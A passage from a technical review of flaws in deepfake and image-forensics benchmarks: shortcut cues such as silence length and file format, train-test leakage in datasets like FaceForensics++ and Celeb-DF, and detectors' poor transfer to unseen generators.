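The gain can't be attributed to image size alone, because the team had also equalised compression, matched the subjects and changed how they cropped the pictures. Equalising compression by itself had improved transfer only marginally, which surprised them because every part of GenImage has the same imbalance, so the cue should have carried over. One explanation they suggest is that generators trained on JPEGs imitate JPEG artefacts. A biased detector might then learn to tell real compression from one generator's imitation of it, which would help little with another generator.

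Other differences remain even in the corrected data. Stable Diffusion learned from LAION, a collection of web images, while the photographs in GenImage come from ImageNet, so a detector might learn the difference in style between the two collections. Some generators also add a hidden fingerprint to their output. Grommelt and colleagues recommend training each detector on the photographs that the generator learned from.

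### Silence in ASVspoof

In speech, the accidental label can be the silence at either end of a recording. Recordings of people usually begin with some silence, but synthetic speech often doesn't, because developers usually trim the silence from the recordings used to train text-to-speech systems.

Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, examined the part of ASVspoof 2019 that contains synthetic and converted speech. They gave a small neural network only the length of each recording's opening silence, in seconds. Its EER on the evaluation set was 15.12%, compared with 50% for guessing. The same approach reached 19.93% and 17.42% on two parts of ASVspoof 2021.

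This showed that silence predicted the label. To test whether ordinary detectors used it, the team trained three kinds of neural network under different conditions. In one, they trimmed the silence from both ends of every recording. In another, they used random 2.4-second slices, which usually left out the beginning and end. The table gives the EER on the evaluation set.

| Network | Whole recording | Random slice | Silence trimmed |
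|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 5.87% | 24.68% | 27.23% |
| CNN | 7.48% | 20.02% | 26.27% |
| LSTM | 8.33% | 19.05% | 27.28% |

Without reliable access to the silence, every network did worse than the tiny program that used only the silence. The team also trained an LSTM on whole recordings and trimmed only the evaluation data, which raised its EER from 7.35% to 35.32%. When they trained RawNet2, an official baseline detector for ASVspoof 2021, on trimmed audio, its EER rose from 3.61% to 15.50%.

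The networks could still learn something from trimmed speech. With it, the CNN had an EER of only 0.68% on the development set, which uses the same six methods of faking as the training data, but 26.27% on the evaluation set, where most of the methods were new. What it had learned from the speech carried over poorly to unfamiliar methods. A short opening silence was common to most text-to-speech systems in the dataset, including the unfamiliar ones, so it made the detectors look much better at recognising new kinds of fake than they were. The size cue in GenImage often made detectors look worse at this than they were.

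Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, tested this cue outside ASVspoof. In the ASVspoof 2019 evaluation set, the median opening silence is 0.77 seconds for genuine speech and 0.05 seconds for fakes. The difference is reversed in In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake recordings of public figures from publicly available sources, where the medians are 0.00 seconds for genuine speech and 0.24 seconds for fakes. A simple classifier that used only the silence at each end of a recording had an EER of 18.82% on ASVspoof and 49.20% on In-the-Wild.

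They also trained small classifiers on the features of WavLM, a general-purpose speech model that they left unchanged. They tried every combination of trimmed and untrimmed audio for training and testing. These are the EERs for one of their 24 configurations:

| Training audio | Test audio | ASVspoof 2019 | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrimmed | Untrimmed | 1.48% | 18.26% |
| Untrimmed | Trimmed | 7.75% | 17.63% |
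| Trimmed | Untrimmed | 5.37% | 16.93% |
| Trimmed | Trimmed | 5.99% | 15.08% |

Testing all four combinations of trimmed and untrimmed training and test audio separates a detector's dependence on silence from any damage that trimming does to the test audio. On ASVspoof, trimming the test audio multiplied the errors of the classifier trained with silence by about five. It made little difference to the classifier trained without silence, so trimming itself had not made the recordings much harder to judge.

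On In-the-Wild, the classifier did best when both sets were trimmed, but the differences are uncertain because there are only 54 speakers per class. Trimming both sets clearly reduced the error in 11 of the 24 configurations. The ASVspoof error of 5.99% is far below the 26% to 27% of the 2021 networks with trimmed audio. A large speech model evidently provides other cues that carry over to new methods of faking.

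### Is silence a real trace of synthesis?

Müller and colleagues accept that silence can be legitimate evidence, because a recorded silence contains faint background noise and traces of the microphone, which a generator may not reproduce perfectly. They object only to the use of the difference in length. One could still defend the older scores by arguing that this difference is also legitimate evidence if text-to-speech systems really do leave out pauses.

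Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing*, tried to separate the amount of silence from its content. They measured the amount as the silent share of each recording:

share of silence = silent frames / all frames

The share of silence in genuine ASVspoof 2019 recordings averages about 0.4. Used alone as a score, this share gave an equal error rate (EER) of 18.2% on the evaluation set. The EER was only 0.39% for one text-to-speech method but between 46% and 48% for the three voice conversion methods. A voice conversion system starts from a real recording and keeps its pauses, so the share of silence hardly changes.

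The team then blanked out all the speech and trained a detector on the remaining silences. Its EER was 6.24%, well below the 18.2% for the share of silence alone, so the position or content of the silences must also carry information. Real pauses can include breaths and the sound of lips meeting, and the team found that generators often lose or distort these sounds. When the team kept the speech and replaced the silences with zeros, the EER of the same type of detector rose from 1.14% to 3.44%. Most of the additional errors were on converted voices.

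So the content of silence seems to be partly a real trace, but some of what the detectors learned from it was specific to the dataset. Zhang and colleagues also tested three detectors on the deepfake part of ASVspoof 2021, which includes speech from other collections and more than 100 methods of faking. Blanking the silences there reduced each detector's EER by 3.5% to 9.1% of its previous value. If the detectors had learned only general traces from the silences, blanking them should have raised the EER.

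The case for the length of silence is weaker. Zhang and colleagues found unusually little silence in text-to-speech from two other datasets, though one of the systems they checked had about as much as real speech. But a forger can defeat the cue by adding a second of silence to a file, and trimming a genuine recording makes it look more like a fake. In *ASVspoof 2021* (2022), the organisers similarly accept that the content of the non-speech parts may be a legitimate cue but treat their length as a property of the database.

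Zhang and colleagues removed every silence, including pauses within sentences, and retrained their detectors on the edited recordings. The EERs on the evaluation set were between 20.1% and 26.4%, compared with 1.14% to 6.76% on untouched recordings. Detection without silence may be less difficult than these rates suggest, because cutting out the pauses also joins pieces of speech that were originally separate, and none of the detectors used a large pretrained speech model. Elabid and Arar, who trimmed only the ends and did use such a model, found much lower error rates.

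### How later editions of ASVspoof responded

The 2021 edition included hidden subsets from which the organisers had removed the non-speech parts. Participants did not know about these subsets, and the results did not affect the ranking. The ten best systems did substantially worse on them, particularly on text-to-speech. *Assessing the Impact of Speaker Identity in Speech Spoofing Detection* (2026) still uses the subsets to test detectors without the silence cue.

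The organisers also found that silence might explain a failure on genuine speech. The deepfake track added real recordings from the 2018 and 2020 Voice Conversion Challenges to those from ASVspoof 2019. The table shows the winning system's results on each group of real recordings, with the same fakes every time. For comparison, the last column gives the EER of a score based only on the share of non-speech, which the organisers calculated on the uncompressed files.

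| Source of genuine speech | Winning system | Share of non-speech alone |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 0.55% | 10.36% |
| Voice Conversion Challenge 2018 | 23.39% | 44.17% |
| Voice Conversion Challenge 2020 | 16.98% | 51.14% |

The system performed very well as long as the real speech came from the collection it had trained on. The share of non-speech even separated genuine ASVspoof recordings from genuine 2018 recordings, with an EER of 11.90%. The organisers suspect that detectors had partly learned to recognise real speech by its typical amount of silence. The evidence is circumstantial, since the collections also differ in speakers and recording equipment.

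Earlier editions of ASVspoof took their genuine speech from about 100 speakers recorded in an echo-free room. For ASVspoof 5, Wang and colleagues used a corpus with more than 4,000 speakers and no studio-quality recordings. According to Rubio and colleagues, the organisers also trimmed the non-speech parts of the evaluation data and evened out the loudness.

The ASVspoof 5 training data still contains the silence cue, although learning it no longer improves a detector's score on the evaluation data. *ASASVIcomtech* (2024), by a team that entered the challenge, reports that speech begins immediately in most of the training files. The files that start with a delay are all either genuine or faked by one of two methods. Rubio and colleagues found that adding the ASVspoof 5 training data to that of 2019 made silence a stronger predictor of the label, so a larger training set can strengthen a shortcut.

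### Controls

The most obvious remedy is to store real and fake files in the same way. Converting everything to JPEG at the end does not quite achieve this, because the photographs have usually been JPEGs before. They are then compressed twice and the fakes only once, and a detector can learn the marks of double compression. Grommelt and colleagues warn that the common practice of compressing random training images has the same flaw. They instead left the photographs alone and compressed only the fakes, at the quality the photographs already had.

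Resizing also leaves traces in an image, so shrinking all the photographs to match the fakes would replace the difference in size with a difference in those traces. Selecting photographs that are already about the right size avoids this but discards most of the data.

Another approach is to construct test images that differ in a known way. Bammey, Nikoukhah and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Semantic Evaluation of Image Forensics Tools*, began with 1,000 raw photographs, which contain the sensor's readings before the camera has processed them. They halved the size of each to suppress the original noise and colour pattern. Then they ran it through two versions of a simulated camera that differed in one setting, such as the amount of noise or the position of the JPEG grid. Finally, they replaced a region of the first version, P₀, with the same region of the second, P₁:

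F = (1 − M) × P₀ + M × P₁

M is 1 inside the chosen region and 0 elsewhere. The finished picture F shows exactly the same scene as the original, so a tool can find the "forged" region only from the trace that the team altered.

Each tool's score is its Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect outline of the region, 0 for guessing and −1 for a perfectly reversed answer. The table shows average scores for four of the 16 tools.

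| Tool | Noise level | Position of colour pattern | Position of JPEG grid | JPEG quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bammey and colleagues' colour-pattern detector | 0.007 | 0.682 | 0.023 | 0.029 |
| ZERO, a JPEG grid detector | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.796 | 0.732 |
| Lin's double-compression algorithm | −0.001 | 0.000 | 0.485 | 0.474 |
| Noiseprint, a learned general-purpose tool | 0.127 | −0.001 | 0.013 | 0.178 |

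Lin's algorithm, which Cattaneo and Roscigno had tested on CASIA, responds here only to differences in compression, as its designers intended. This helps explain the CASIA result, because an algorithm can measure compression correctly and still get a misleading score if a benchmark's tampered files have a different compression history for reasons unrelated to the tampering.

Noiseprint, which learns its own features, is somewhat sensitive to noise and JPEG quality but not to shifts in either grid. An ordinary benchmark could not have revealed this, because a splice may change all of these at once.

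The test has limits. It does not fully isolate every cue, because the images that differ in JPEG quality nearly always differ in grid position too. Members of the team had developed several of the best-performing tools. Every image contains an altered region, so the test cannot measure a false positive rate for authentic photographs, though the team noticed that many tools raised false alarms.

*How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (Zhou and Wang, June 2026) applied some of these controls to detectors that need no training on labelled fakes, using 800 photographs and 700 fakes from GenImage. One of the detectors passes an image through Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder and measures how much it changes, on the assumption that generated images change less. With one measure of change, its AUC was 0.740 on the original files and 0.762 after the researchers compressed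 all the images to quality 50.

Zhou and Wang suspected that this gain came from the file formats rather than from the loss of detail. The photographs were already JPEGs, so further compression initially affected them less than it affected the PNG fakes. They saved every image as a JPEG at a quality of 95 and repeated the test. Compression now raised the AUC from 0.749 to 0.760, half the earlier gain. Almost all of this smaller gain came from BigGAN, whose AUC rose from 0.879 to 0.979. The researchers attribute this to the way BigGAN's small, enlarged images react to compression. The photographs had still been saved once more than the fakes, so the correction may not have removed the whole effect of the formats.

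On images without the extra compression, the correction changed no detector's overall AUC by more than about 0.01. These detectors had not learned from GenImage's labels, and they evidently made little use of its format difference in this test. The format difference mainly distorted measurements of their robustness to compression.

Resizing had a much larger effect. With another way of measuring the change, the same detector's AUC rose from 0.528 to 0.911 on BigGAN and fell from 0.989 to 0.834 on Midjourney when Zhou and Wang resized the images to a common size instead of keeping the original resolution. These figures come from only 100 fakes per generator, but the differences are too large to dismiss as noise.

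The controls can also rule out file format as the cause of a poor result. Another detector in the audit adds noise to a picture and measures how much its features change, on the assumption that those of real photographs change less. At one noise level, it did worse than guessing on two generators, with AUCs of 0.408 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.445 on Wukong. After the correction, the AUCs were 0.400 and 0.436, so the difference between JPEG and PNG was not the cause. With less noise, both rose above 0.5.

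## Training and test sets that share people, scenes or source files

A benchmark can give misleading scores even if it stores its real and fake files in exactly the same way, because its test files may share people, scenes or source files with its training files. This overlap is called leakage. It lets a detector match a face, a room or a single photograph to its training data and repeat the label that went with it. Leakage helps only with test items that resemble particular training items, whereas a shortcut such as the opening silence in ASVspoof can also help with speakers who weren't in the training data.

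### Splitting 5,000 frames

Take 100 short videos of 100 different people, half of them real and half fake. A researcher extracts 50 frames from each, which gives 5,000 pictures, and assigns each picture at random to the training set (with a chance of 80%) or the test set (20%). No picture is in both sets. But a given person is absent from the training set only if all 50 of their frames land in the test set, and the chance of that is:

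0.2⁵⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻³⁵

When frames from every video appear in both the training and test sets, the test contains no new people. Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so a program with no method for detecting forgery could copy the label of the most similar training frame and get almost every test frame right.

The researcher could instead put 80 people in the training set and the other 20 in the test set. The number of pictures in each set hardly changes, but the program can no longer label a test picture by copying the label from a training picture of the same person.

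| | Split by frame | Split by person |
|---|---|---|
| Training frames | about 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Test frames | about 1,000 | 1,000 |
| New people in the test | 0 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| Accuracy of the copying program | close to 100% | around 50% |

The second test is also less precise than a test on 1,000 unrelated frames would be. If the program gives all of a person's frames the same label, it makes only 20 separate guesses, one per person, and could easily score 40% or 60% by luck.

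### Other routes

Cutting several blocks from one picture has the same effect as taking several frames from one video. Columbia's 1,845 blocks come from only 322 pictures, so a random split would often put parts of the same picture in both the training and test sets.

Training and test sets can also share cameras, as in Korus's test, where the photos in both sets came from the same four cameras. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) examined a close parallel in medical imaging, a dataset of tissue slides whose training and test sets shared no patients. But every test slide came from an institution that had also supplied training slides, and each institution's staining and scanning leave distinctive marks.

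Near-duplicates are harder to spot. The same photograph may be on several websites, or a forger may have made several versions of it. In *IMDL-BenCo*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found groups of near-identical images in NIST16, an early NIST collection, and reported that scores were abnormally high when researchers split it at random into training and test sets. They released a cleaned version with 183 images, which *A Unified Framework for Image Manipulation Localization Under Multi-Type Weak Supervision* (2026) uses to avoid this problem.

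Exact copies occur even in prominent datasets. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) examined seven general-purpose collections and found that each had images in both its training and test sets. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) shows two programs from one benchmark that produce pixel-identical images, one on each side of the published train-test split.

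Some recent forensic papers check for copies. *OCBI* (2026) keeps CASIA images from the same source together when it splits them, and reports no identical image hashes across its training and test lists. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it normally changes if even one pixel does, so this check misses photos that have been cropped or saved again. The benchmark *So-Fake* (2025) instead compares images by the features of a general-purpose model and treats a similarity above 0.9 as a possible duplicate. To save computation, it sampled only 10% of the real images from each of two sets. Any given pair of duplicates had a 1% chance (10% × 10%) of both being sampled, so the check could reveal widespread copying but would miss most isolated cases.

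A researcher can also leak information by choosing a model or threshold according to its test results. Suppose a team tests 20 programs that guess at random whether each of 100 files is fake. Each has an expected accuracy of 50%, but the best of the 20 will score about 59% on average. With 10,000 files, the best would score about 51%. Many forensic test sets are small enough for this to matter.

The usual remedy is to make such choices on a third group of files, the validation set. Some scoring rules bypass it. *IMDL-BenCo* warns about one called "optimal-F1", which uses the threshold that works best on the test images, and notes that papers sometimes report it simply as F1. Its own comparisons use a fixed threshold of 0.5.

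### Eight types of leakage

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines leakage more broadly, as any spurious relationship between the inputs and the answer that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. Many shortcuts would also count as leakage under this definition. The paper's taxonomy has eight types of leakage, and the last column of the table adds forensic examples.

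| Type | Problem | Example in forensics |
|---|---|---|
| L1.1 | No separate test set | Scoring a detector on its own training images |
| L1.2 | Processing the data before splitting it | Making extra copies of rare fakes, which then land on both sides |
| L1.3 | Selecting features with the test set | Choosing which JPEG frequencies to measure by their results on all images |
| L1.4 | Duplicates | Near-identical pictures in NIST16 |
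| L2 | Features that should not be available | A file name that reveals the label |
| L3.1 | Test data older than the training data | Training on 2026 fakes and testing on 2024 ones to predict results on future fakes |
| L3.2 | Related training and test items | Frames from one video on both sides |
| L3.3 | An unrepresentative test set | Testing only front-facing faces and claiming success on all video |

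Whether dependence between training and test samples (L3.2) is an error depends on what the study claims. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted gene mutations from tissue images. It was meant to make predictions for new patients, but the same patients appeared in its training and test sets. In forensics, testing a detector on cameras that also appear in its training data would be fair for a newsroom that only checks footage from its own cameras, but not for one that receives clips from the public.

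The preprint *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) found 22 papers documenting leakage in 17 fields, with 294 affected studies. Kapoor and Narayanan call this a lower bound, since most of the reviews looked only at the text of papers, not the code. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's reproducibility crisis page had grown to 41 papers, 30 fields and 648 affected studies. Media forensics is not among the fields in the preprint. The nearest is computer security, where a review had found pitfalls of some kind in all 30 papers it examined.

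### The FaceForensics++ split

Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues (2019) made each fake in *FaceForensics++* from two real videos. The target video supplies the scene and the person whose face the software alters, and the source video supplies the new face or expression. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) illustrates the pairing with videos 000 and 003, each the source for a fake version of the other. The dataset now includes five manipulation methods, so one pair produces 12 related files, two real and ten fake.

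The official split assigns 720 of the real videos to training, 140 to validation and 140 to testing, and puts both videos of a pair in the same set. A test fake therefore never shares a scene or source video with the training data. But the training and test fakes share manipulation methods and processing, so a high score is weak evidence that a detector can catch other kinds of fake.

A random split of the frames removes this protection, for the same reason as in the example of 100 people. A random split of the video files is not enough either. If 80% of the files go into training, the chance that none of a test file's 11 relatives is in the training set is 0.2¹¹, or about two in 100 million. Splitting the 1,000 real videos at random and keeping each one's fake versions with it would keep frames and scenes on one side, but about 80% of the test videos would still have their partner in the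 training set.

*Architecture-Adaptive Uncertainty Fusion for Deepfake Detection* (2026) divides FaceForensics++ by video to prevent leakage between frames, while the biometric benchmark divides it by pair. *DeepFakes Evolution* (2020) uses different people in its training and test sets, "unlike some previous studies", but does not name those studies.

Even the official FaceForensics++ split may put the same person in both the training and test sets. *ID-Reveal* (2020) notes that the dataset does not record which videos show the same person. The 1,000 sequences also come from only 977 YouTube videos, according to the catalogue entry *Face Forensics++ Benchmark Dataset*, so some were cut from the same upload. Keeping pairs together does not prevent two such sequences from being placed in different sets.

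### How much leakage changes the scores

Researchers have seldom measured how much leakage inflates forensic scores. *Pulse or Provenance?* (Harraq and Aldwairi, 2026) provides the most detailed figures, from an audit of the official splits of Celeb-DF and Celeb-DF++. The test lists select individual videos rather than people. Every fake in the Celeb-DF++ test set shows a celebrity who also appears in the training data, and around 80% of those fakes were made from a real training video.

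One experiment measured the effect of shared people on a small classifier that uses the features of CLIP, a general-purpose image model. Removing every training fake that showed the same two people as a test fake gave an AUC of 0.759. Removing an equal number of random training items gave 0.819. The shared pairs therefore raised the AUC by about 0.06 beyond the benefit of having more data.

Another kind of overlap lowered scores. When the two researchers removed the real training videos that were sources for the test fakes, the AUC rose by 0.012 for CLIP and 0.040 for Xception, an older image network. A detector that has learned to classify a scene as real may misclassify a fake set in the same scene. Leakage can therefore favour one detector over another without raising every score.

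Researchers who design their own tests can create larger leaks. One common test leaves out a forgery method during training and then tests on its fakes, but it needs real videos for comparison, and these may come from the training set. Harraq and Aldwairi tried this with CLIP and with a weak detector that uses colour changes in the face, intended to reveal a pulse, and fine detail around the lips. These are the average AUCs over 21 methods:

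| Real videos and people | Weak detector | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Test videos also in training | 0.929 | 0.994 |
| New test videos, familiar people | 0.600 | 0.971 |
| New test videos, new people | 0.634 | 0.947 |

The weak detector's score fell by about 0.30, and nearly all of the drop came from testing on new real videos. It had apparently memorised the real videos it was trained on and treated everything else as fake. CLIP's score fell by only 0.05, about half of it from the change of people. Leakage had also made the detectors look similar by shrinking the gap between them from 0.313 to 0.065. The test set had only about 100 real videos, from nine people, but the weak detector's drop is far larger than the uncertainty.

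This overlap does not affect most of the Celeb-DF++ scores from detectors trained on FaceForensics++, because those detectors did not train on Celeb-DF. Effort did train on Celeb-DF, so the overlap may affect its AUC of 0.830.

Testing on a different dataset does not fully prevent leakage, because datasets can be related. *Honest Fusion Evaluation for Cross-Domain Deepfake Detection* (2026) compared a trained combination of several detectors with a simpler one. The trained combination's advantage was 3.71 percentage points on the split with the most leakage, 1.19 when the test dataset was left out of training, and 0.28 when the whole family of related datasets was left out. The 0.28-point advantage came mostly from one of three runs and was not statistically significant in any of them.

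None of these experiments measures the effect of a random frame split on FaceForensics++, so the size of that error remains unclear.

### Do detectors recognise people?

*Implicit Identity Leakage* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) argues that detectors learn who is in a picture without being trained to. A face swap is imperfect, so the person in the fake doesn't look exactly like either the source or the target. The training data therefore contains a group of real faces and a group of blended ones, and a detector can learn to tell the groups apart by their identities. Despite the name, this is closer to a shortcut than to leakage, because it doesn't require the same people to appear in both the training and test sets.

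The team trained five networks on FaceForensics++ to separate real from fake, froze them, and trained a linear probe on their features to name the person shown. The probes worked to varying degrees, even on two datasets that the networks had not trained on. But a network can hold information about identity without using it, so the team also tried to measure its influence on the score. They divided each face into a 16 × 16 grid and calculated:

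I = [f(whole face) − f(blank)] − sum over patches of [f(patch alone) − f(blank)]

Here *f* is the detector's score, and *I* is the part of it that depends on combinations of patches. The team treats *I* as the contribution of identity, since a single patch rarely shows who someone is. When *I* alone was used to separate real from fake, the AUC was 0.815 to 0.996 on FaceForensics++ and 0.444 to 0.495 on Celeb-DF.

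Whatever I measures helped on the familiar dataset but not on the other. It may not be identity, because a mismatch in lighting between the face and the neck also involves several patches. The numbers of training and test videos match the official split, which keeps paired videos together, so memorizing particular people is unlikely to explain an AUC of 0.996.

To remedy this, they create extra fakes by swapping only part of a face and train the detector to locate the altered area, so that it relies on local detail. They also use ordinary augmentation, randomly cropping, blurring or compressing the training images. The table gives the AUC for one of their networks, trained on FaceForensics++.

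| Training | FaceForensics++ | Celeb-DF | DFDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.999 | 0.641 | 0.487 |
| With augmentation | 0.997 | 0.801 | 0.625 |
| With augmentation and partial swaps | 0.998 | 0.867 | 0.679 |
| With all of these and the local detector | 0.997 | 0.912 | 0.715 |

The gains on the other two datasets are large, though the FaceForensics++ score doesn't reflect them. Augmentation accounts for about 60% of the improvement on each. Dong and colleagues suggest that augmentation disrupts identity, but people usually remain recognisable in a slightly blurred or compressed picture, and blurring and compression also weaken cues from earlier compression. The partial swaps also add new kinds of fake. The remedy clearly helps, but the results don't establish that it does so by hiding who is pictured.

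In speech, sharing voices between training and test sets had a small effect in one direct measurement. *SpeechFake* (2025) trained a detector on 100 real speakers and 10 synthetic voices. The detector's equal error rate was 0.01% on familiar synthetic voices and 0.64% on new ones, so it may have memorised some voices but mostly relied on other cues.

Dar and Ross (2026), in *Probing Speaker Identity Sensitivity in Audio Deepfake Detectors*, suspect that speaker identity plays a larger role. They calculate how much a detector's score would vary if they shifted it according to the recording's similarity to different speakers, and find that the variation is 29 to 52 times higher for misclassified recordings. But the calculation doesn't involve running the detector on another voice, and the same shift moves a score near the threshold, where errors are most likely, much more than one close to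 0 or 1.

They then used voice conversion to change the speaker in 500 genuine recordings. Scores changed 19 to 30 times more for the recordings they had marked as sensitive than for the others. But voice conversion also makes a genuine recording synthetic, which should raise its score regardless of who is speaking. Also converting each recording to its own speaker's voice would separate the two effects.

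## Detecting fakes from generators absent from the training data

A detector can learn genuine traces of forgery and still miss most of the fakes from a new generator, because each generator's traces are partly specific to that generator. For example, the faint pattern left by upsampling depends on the design of the generator's decoder. Generators with similar designs tend to leave similar traces, but a new design may leave quite different ones.

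Suppose a detector takes two measurements of each image: *a*, the strength of a trace left by generator A, and *b*, the strength of a trace left by generator B. Its score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁a + w₂b

The training data contains real photographs and fakes from A, but no fakes from B.

| Image | a | b | In the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Fake from A | 1 | 0 | Yes |
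| Fake from B | 0 | 1 | No |

Training increases w₁ until the fakes from A score higher than the photographs. But *b* is 0 for every training image, so changing w₂ doesn't affect the training error, and if w₂ starts at 0 it stays there. A fake from B then gets the same score as a real photograph, because the score depends only on A's trace, and the detector classifies any image without that trace as real.

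### Training on a single GAN

An early test of transfer between generators gave encouraging results. In *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (2019), Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues tested whether a "universal" detector could recognise fakes from 11 generators based on convolutional neural networks, a common design for image software. The only generator they used for training was ProGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN) from 2017.

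*Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (Ojha, Li and Lee, 2023) describes how Wang's team trained a ResNet50 detector on 360,000 ProGAN images from 20 object categories and as many real images. The team randomly blurred and compressed the training images, which proved critical for transfer, and the detector could then recognise fakes from several other GANs.

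In *Detecting CNN-Generated Facial Images in Real-World Scenarios*, Hulzebosch, Ibrahimi and Worring (2020) tested detectors of generated faces on images from generators and datasets not used in training, and on processed copies of images. They concluded that such detectors were not yet robust enough for real-world use.

### The failure on diffusion models

Ojha and colleagues later ran the ProGAN-trained detector on images from newer families of generators. Two were diffusion models, and the third, DALL-E, was an autoregressive model, which builds a picture piece by piece.

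| Generator | Family | Real images passed | Fakes caught | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | GAN | 98.64% | 62.91% | 80.77% |
| GauGAN | GAN | 99.40% | 59.10% | 79.25% |
| Latent diffusion | Diffusion | 99.61% | 3.05% | 51.33% |
| Guided diffusion | Diffusion | 99.14% | 4.67% | 51.90% |
| DALL-E | Autoregressive | 99.61% | 4.90% | 52.26% |

The detector's 51% accuracy came from calling nearly every image real, not from guessing separately on each one. Ojha and colleagues describe its real class as a "sink" for anything that lacks the traces of a GAN. When they plotted the detector's internal features, the ProGAN fakes formed one tight cluster, while the diffusion fakes were in a second, looser cluster with the real photographs.

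They also compared the average frequency patterns of images from several generators. The GAN images had a distinct repeating pattern of peaks, which was absent from diffusion images and real photographs. They suspect the detector had learned to look for that pattern. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since Mandelli and colleagues found that removing such peaks from synthetic images badly hurt the performance of only one of five other detectors.

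The detector flagged 3.05% of the latent diffusion images and 0.39% of the real images in the same test, so a fake was about eight times as likely to be flagged. Some of the signal it had learned to detect evidently carried over to the new fakes, but it was seldom strong enough to cross the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught more fakes, but Ojha and colleagues report that the detector did worse than their own method even with the best threshold chosen in hindsight.

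### Features from a general image-text model

One method keeps the detector's training data from shaping the features at all. It uses an unchanged copy of CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures to their captions from 400 million examples. CLIP converts each image into a list of 768 numbers, and the method was tested with two simple ways of classifying those lists.

The first, called nearest neighbour, stores the features of every training image. It labels a new image *x* by finding the closest stored fake and the closest stored real image:

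fake if min d(x, stored fakes) < min d(x, stored real images)

Here *d* is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers. The second method is a linear probe. Both methods used only ProGAN fakes and the matching real images for training.

On images from DALL-E and three diffusion models, nearest neighbour was 25.90 points more accurate than the older detector, and the probe was 23.39 points more accurate. Mean average precision, which measures how well the scores rank fakes above real images, rose by 15.05 points for nearest neighbour and 19.49 for the probe, so the gain did not come only from a better threshold. Fakes from diffusion models also worked as training data for detecting GAN fakes. But the method no longer worked well when CLIP was replaced with a model trained on the much smaller ImageNet collection, so the variety of the pretraining data seems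 to matter.

Training a detector only on ProGAN images and testing it on other generators is still standard. *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 97.3% on the generators Ojha and colleagues assembled, up from 94.6% for the previous best method. *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025), a survey, argues that high accuracy after training on so few generators suggests that a detector has found something common to generated images. The argument is reasonable, but researchers have had the same test generators since 2023 and can favour designs that do well on them.

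### GenImage's eight-by-eight matrix

GenImage made transfer between generators part of a large public benchmark. *Relative Patch Response Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) lists GenImage's eight generators as ADM, BigGAN, Glide, Midjourney, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, VQDM and Wukong. Researchers usually train a detector on images from one generator and test it on images from all eight. Repeating this for each generator produces a matrix of 64 scores, 56 of which are for generators the detector was not trained on.

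According to the survey, detectors are typically near perfect on the generator they were trained on but do poorly on other families of generators. Detectors trained on diffusion models instead of GANs still have this problem, and can fail even on other diffusion models.

The results that Grommelt and colleagues obtained on GenImage fit this description. They trained ResNet50 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 1.5 or Wukong, and its average accuracy over all eight generators was 71.68%. If it was perfect on those three generators, its average on the other five must have been:

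(8 × 71.68% − 3 × 100%) / 5 = 54.7%

This is slightly better than guessing, though the figure would be a little higher if the detector made some mistakes on the first three. Differences in file format and image size within GenImage caused part of the failure, so the matrix made transfer between generators look harder than it was.

Near-perfect scores on GenImage today often come from tests that don't follow the procedure of training on one generator. In *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 1B*, for example, Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026) report 99.99% accuracy for their company's detector, with 11 errors on 100,000 images. The company says it made no changes to the detector for the benchmark, but the detector could still have been trained on other images from the same eight generators, so the score doesn't measure transfer to unfamiliar ones.

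### Testing in order of release

In practice, a detector can learn from every generator released so far, but it must also detect fakes from the next one. *AI-GenBench* (Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2025) tests this, following an earlier experiment by researchers at Adobe with 14 generators. Its dataset contains 180,000 fakes from 36 generators released between March 2017 and August 2024, and as many real photographs from four collections.

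The benchmark sorts the generators by release date into nine groups of four. A detector is trained on the oldest group and tested on the second, then trained on the first two and tested on the third, and so on. The main score is the average AUC over these eight tests. The benchmark also compresses, blurs, resizes or crops the test images to imitate what happens to pictures online.

The team compared three general image models. For each, they trained one detector that left the model unchanged and added a linear probe, and another that retrained the whole model. These are the average AUCs on the next group:

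| General model | Linear probe | Whole model retrained |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 version | 0.777 | 0.818 |
| CLIP, larger ViT-L version | 0.885 | 0.920 |
| DINOv2 | 0.885 | 0.942 |

Detectors usually transferred fairly well to the next group of generators. Their scores dropped slightly on the first few latent and text-guided diffusion models, and dropped most on the group containing Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 and DeepFloyd IF. The larger drop is surprising because the training data by then included Latent Diffusion, the design on which Stable Diffusion is based. Evidently, two generators can share a design and still leave different traces.

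AUC also doesn't measure how well a detector's decision threshold is set. The retrained DINOv2 detector had an AUC of 0.942 but an accuracy of only 84.1%, so it misclassified about one image in six.

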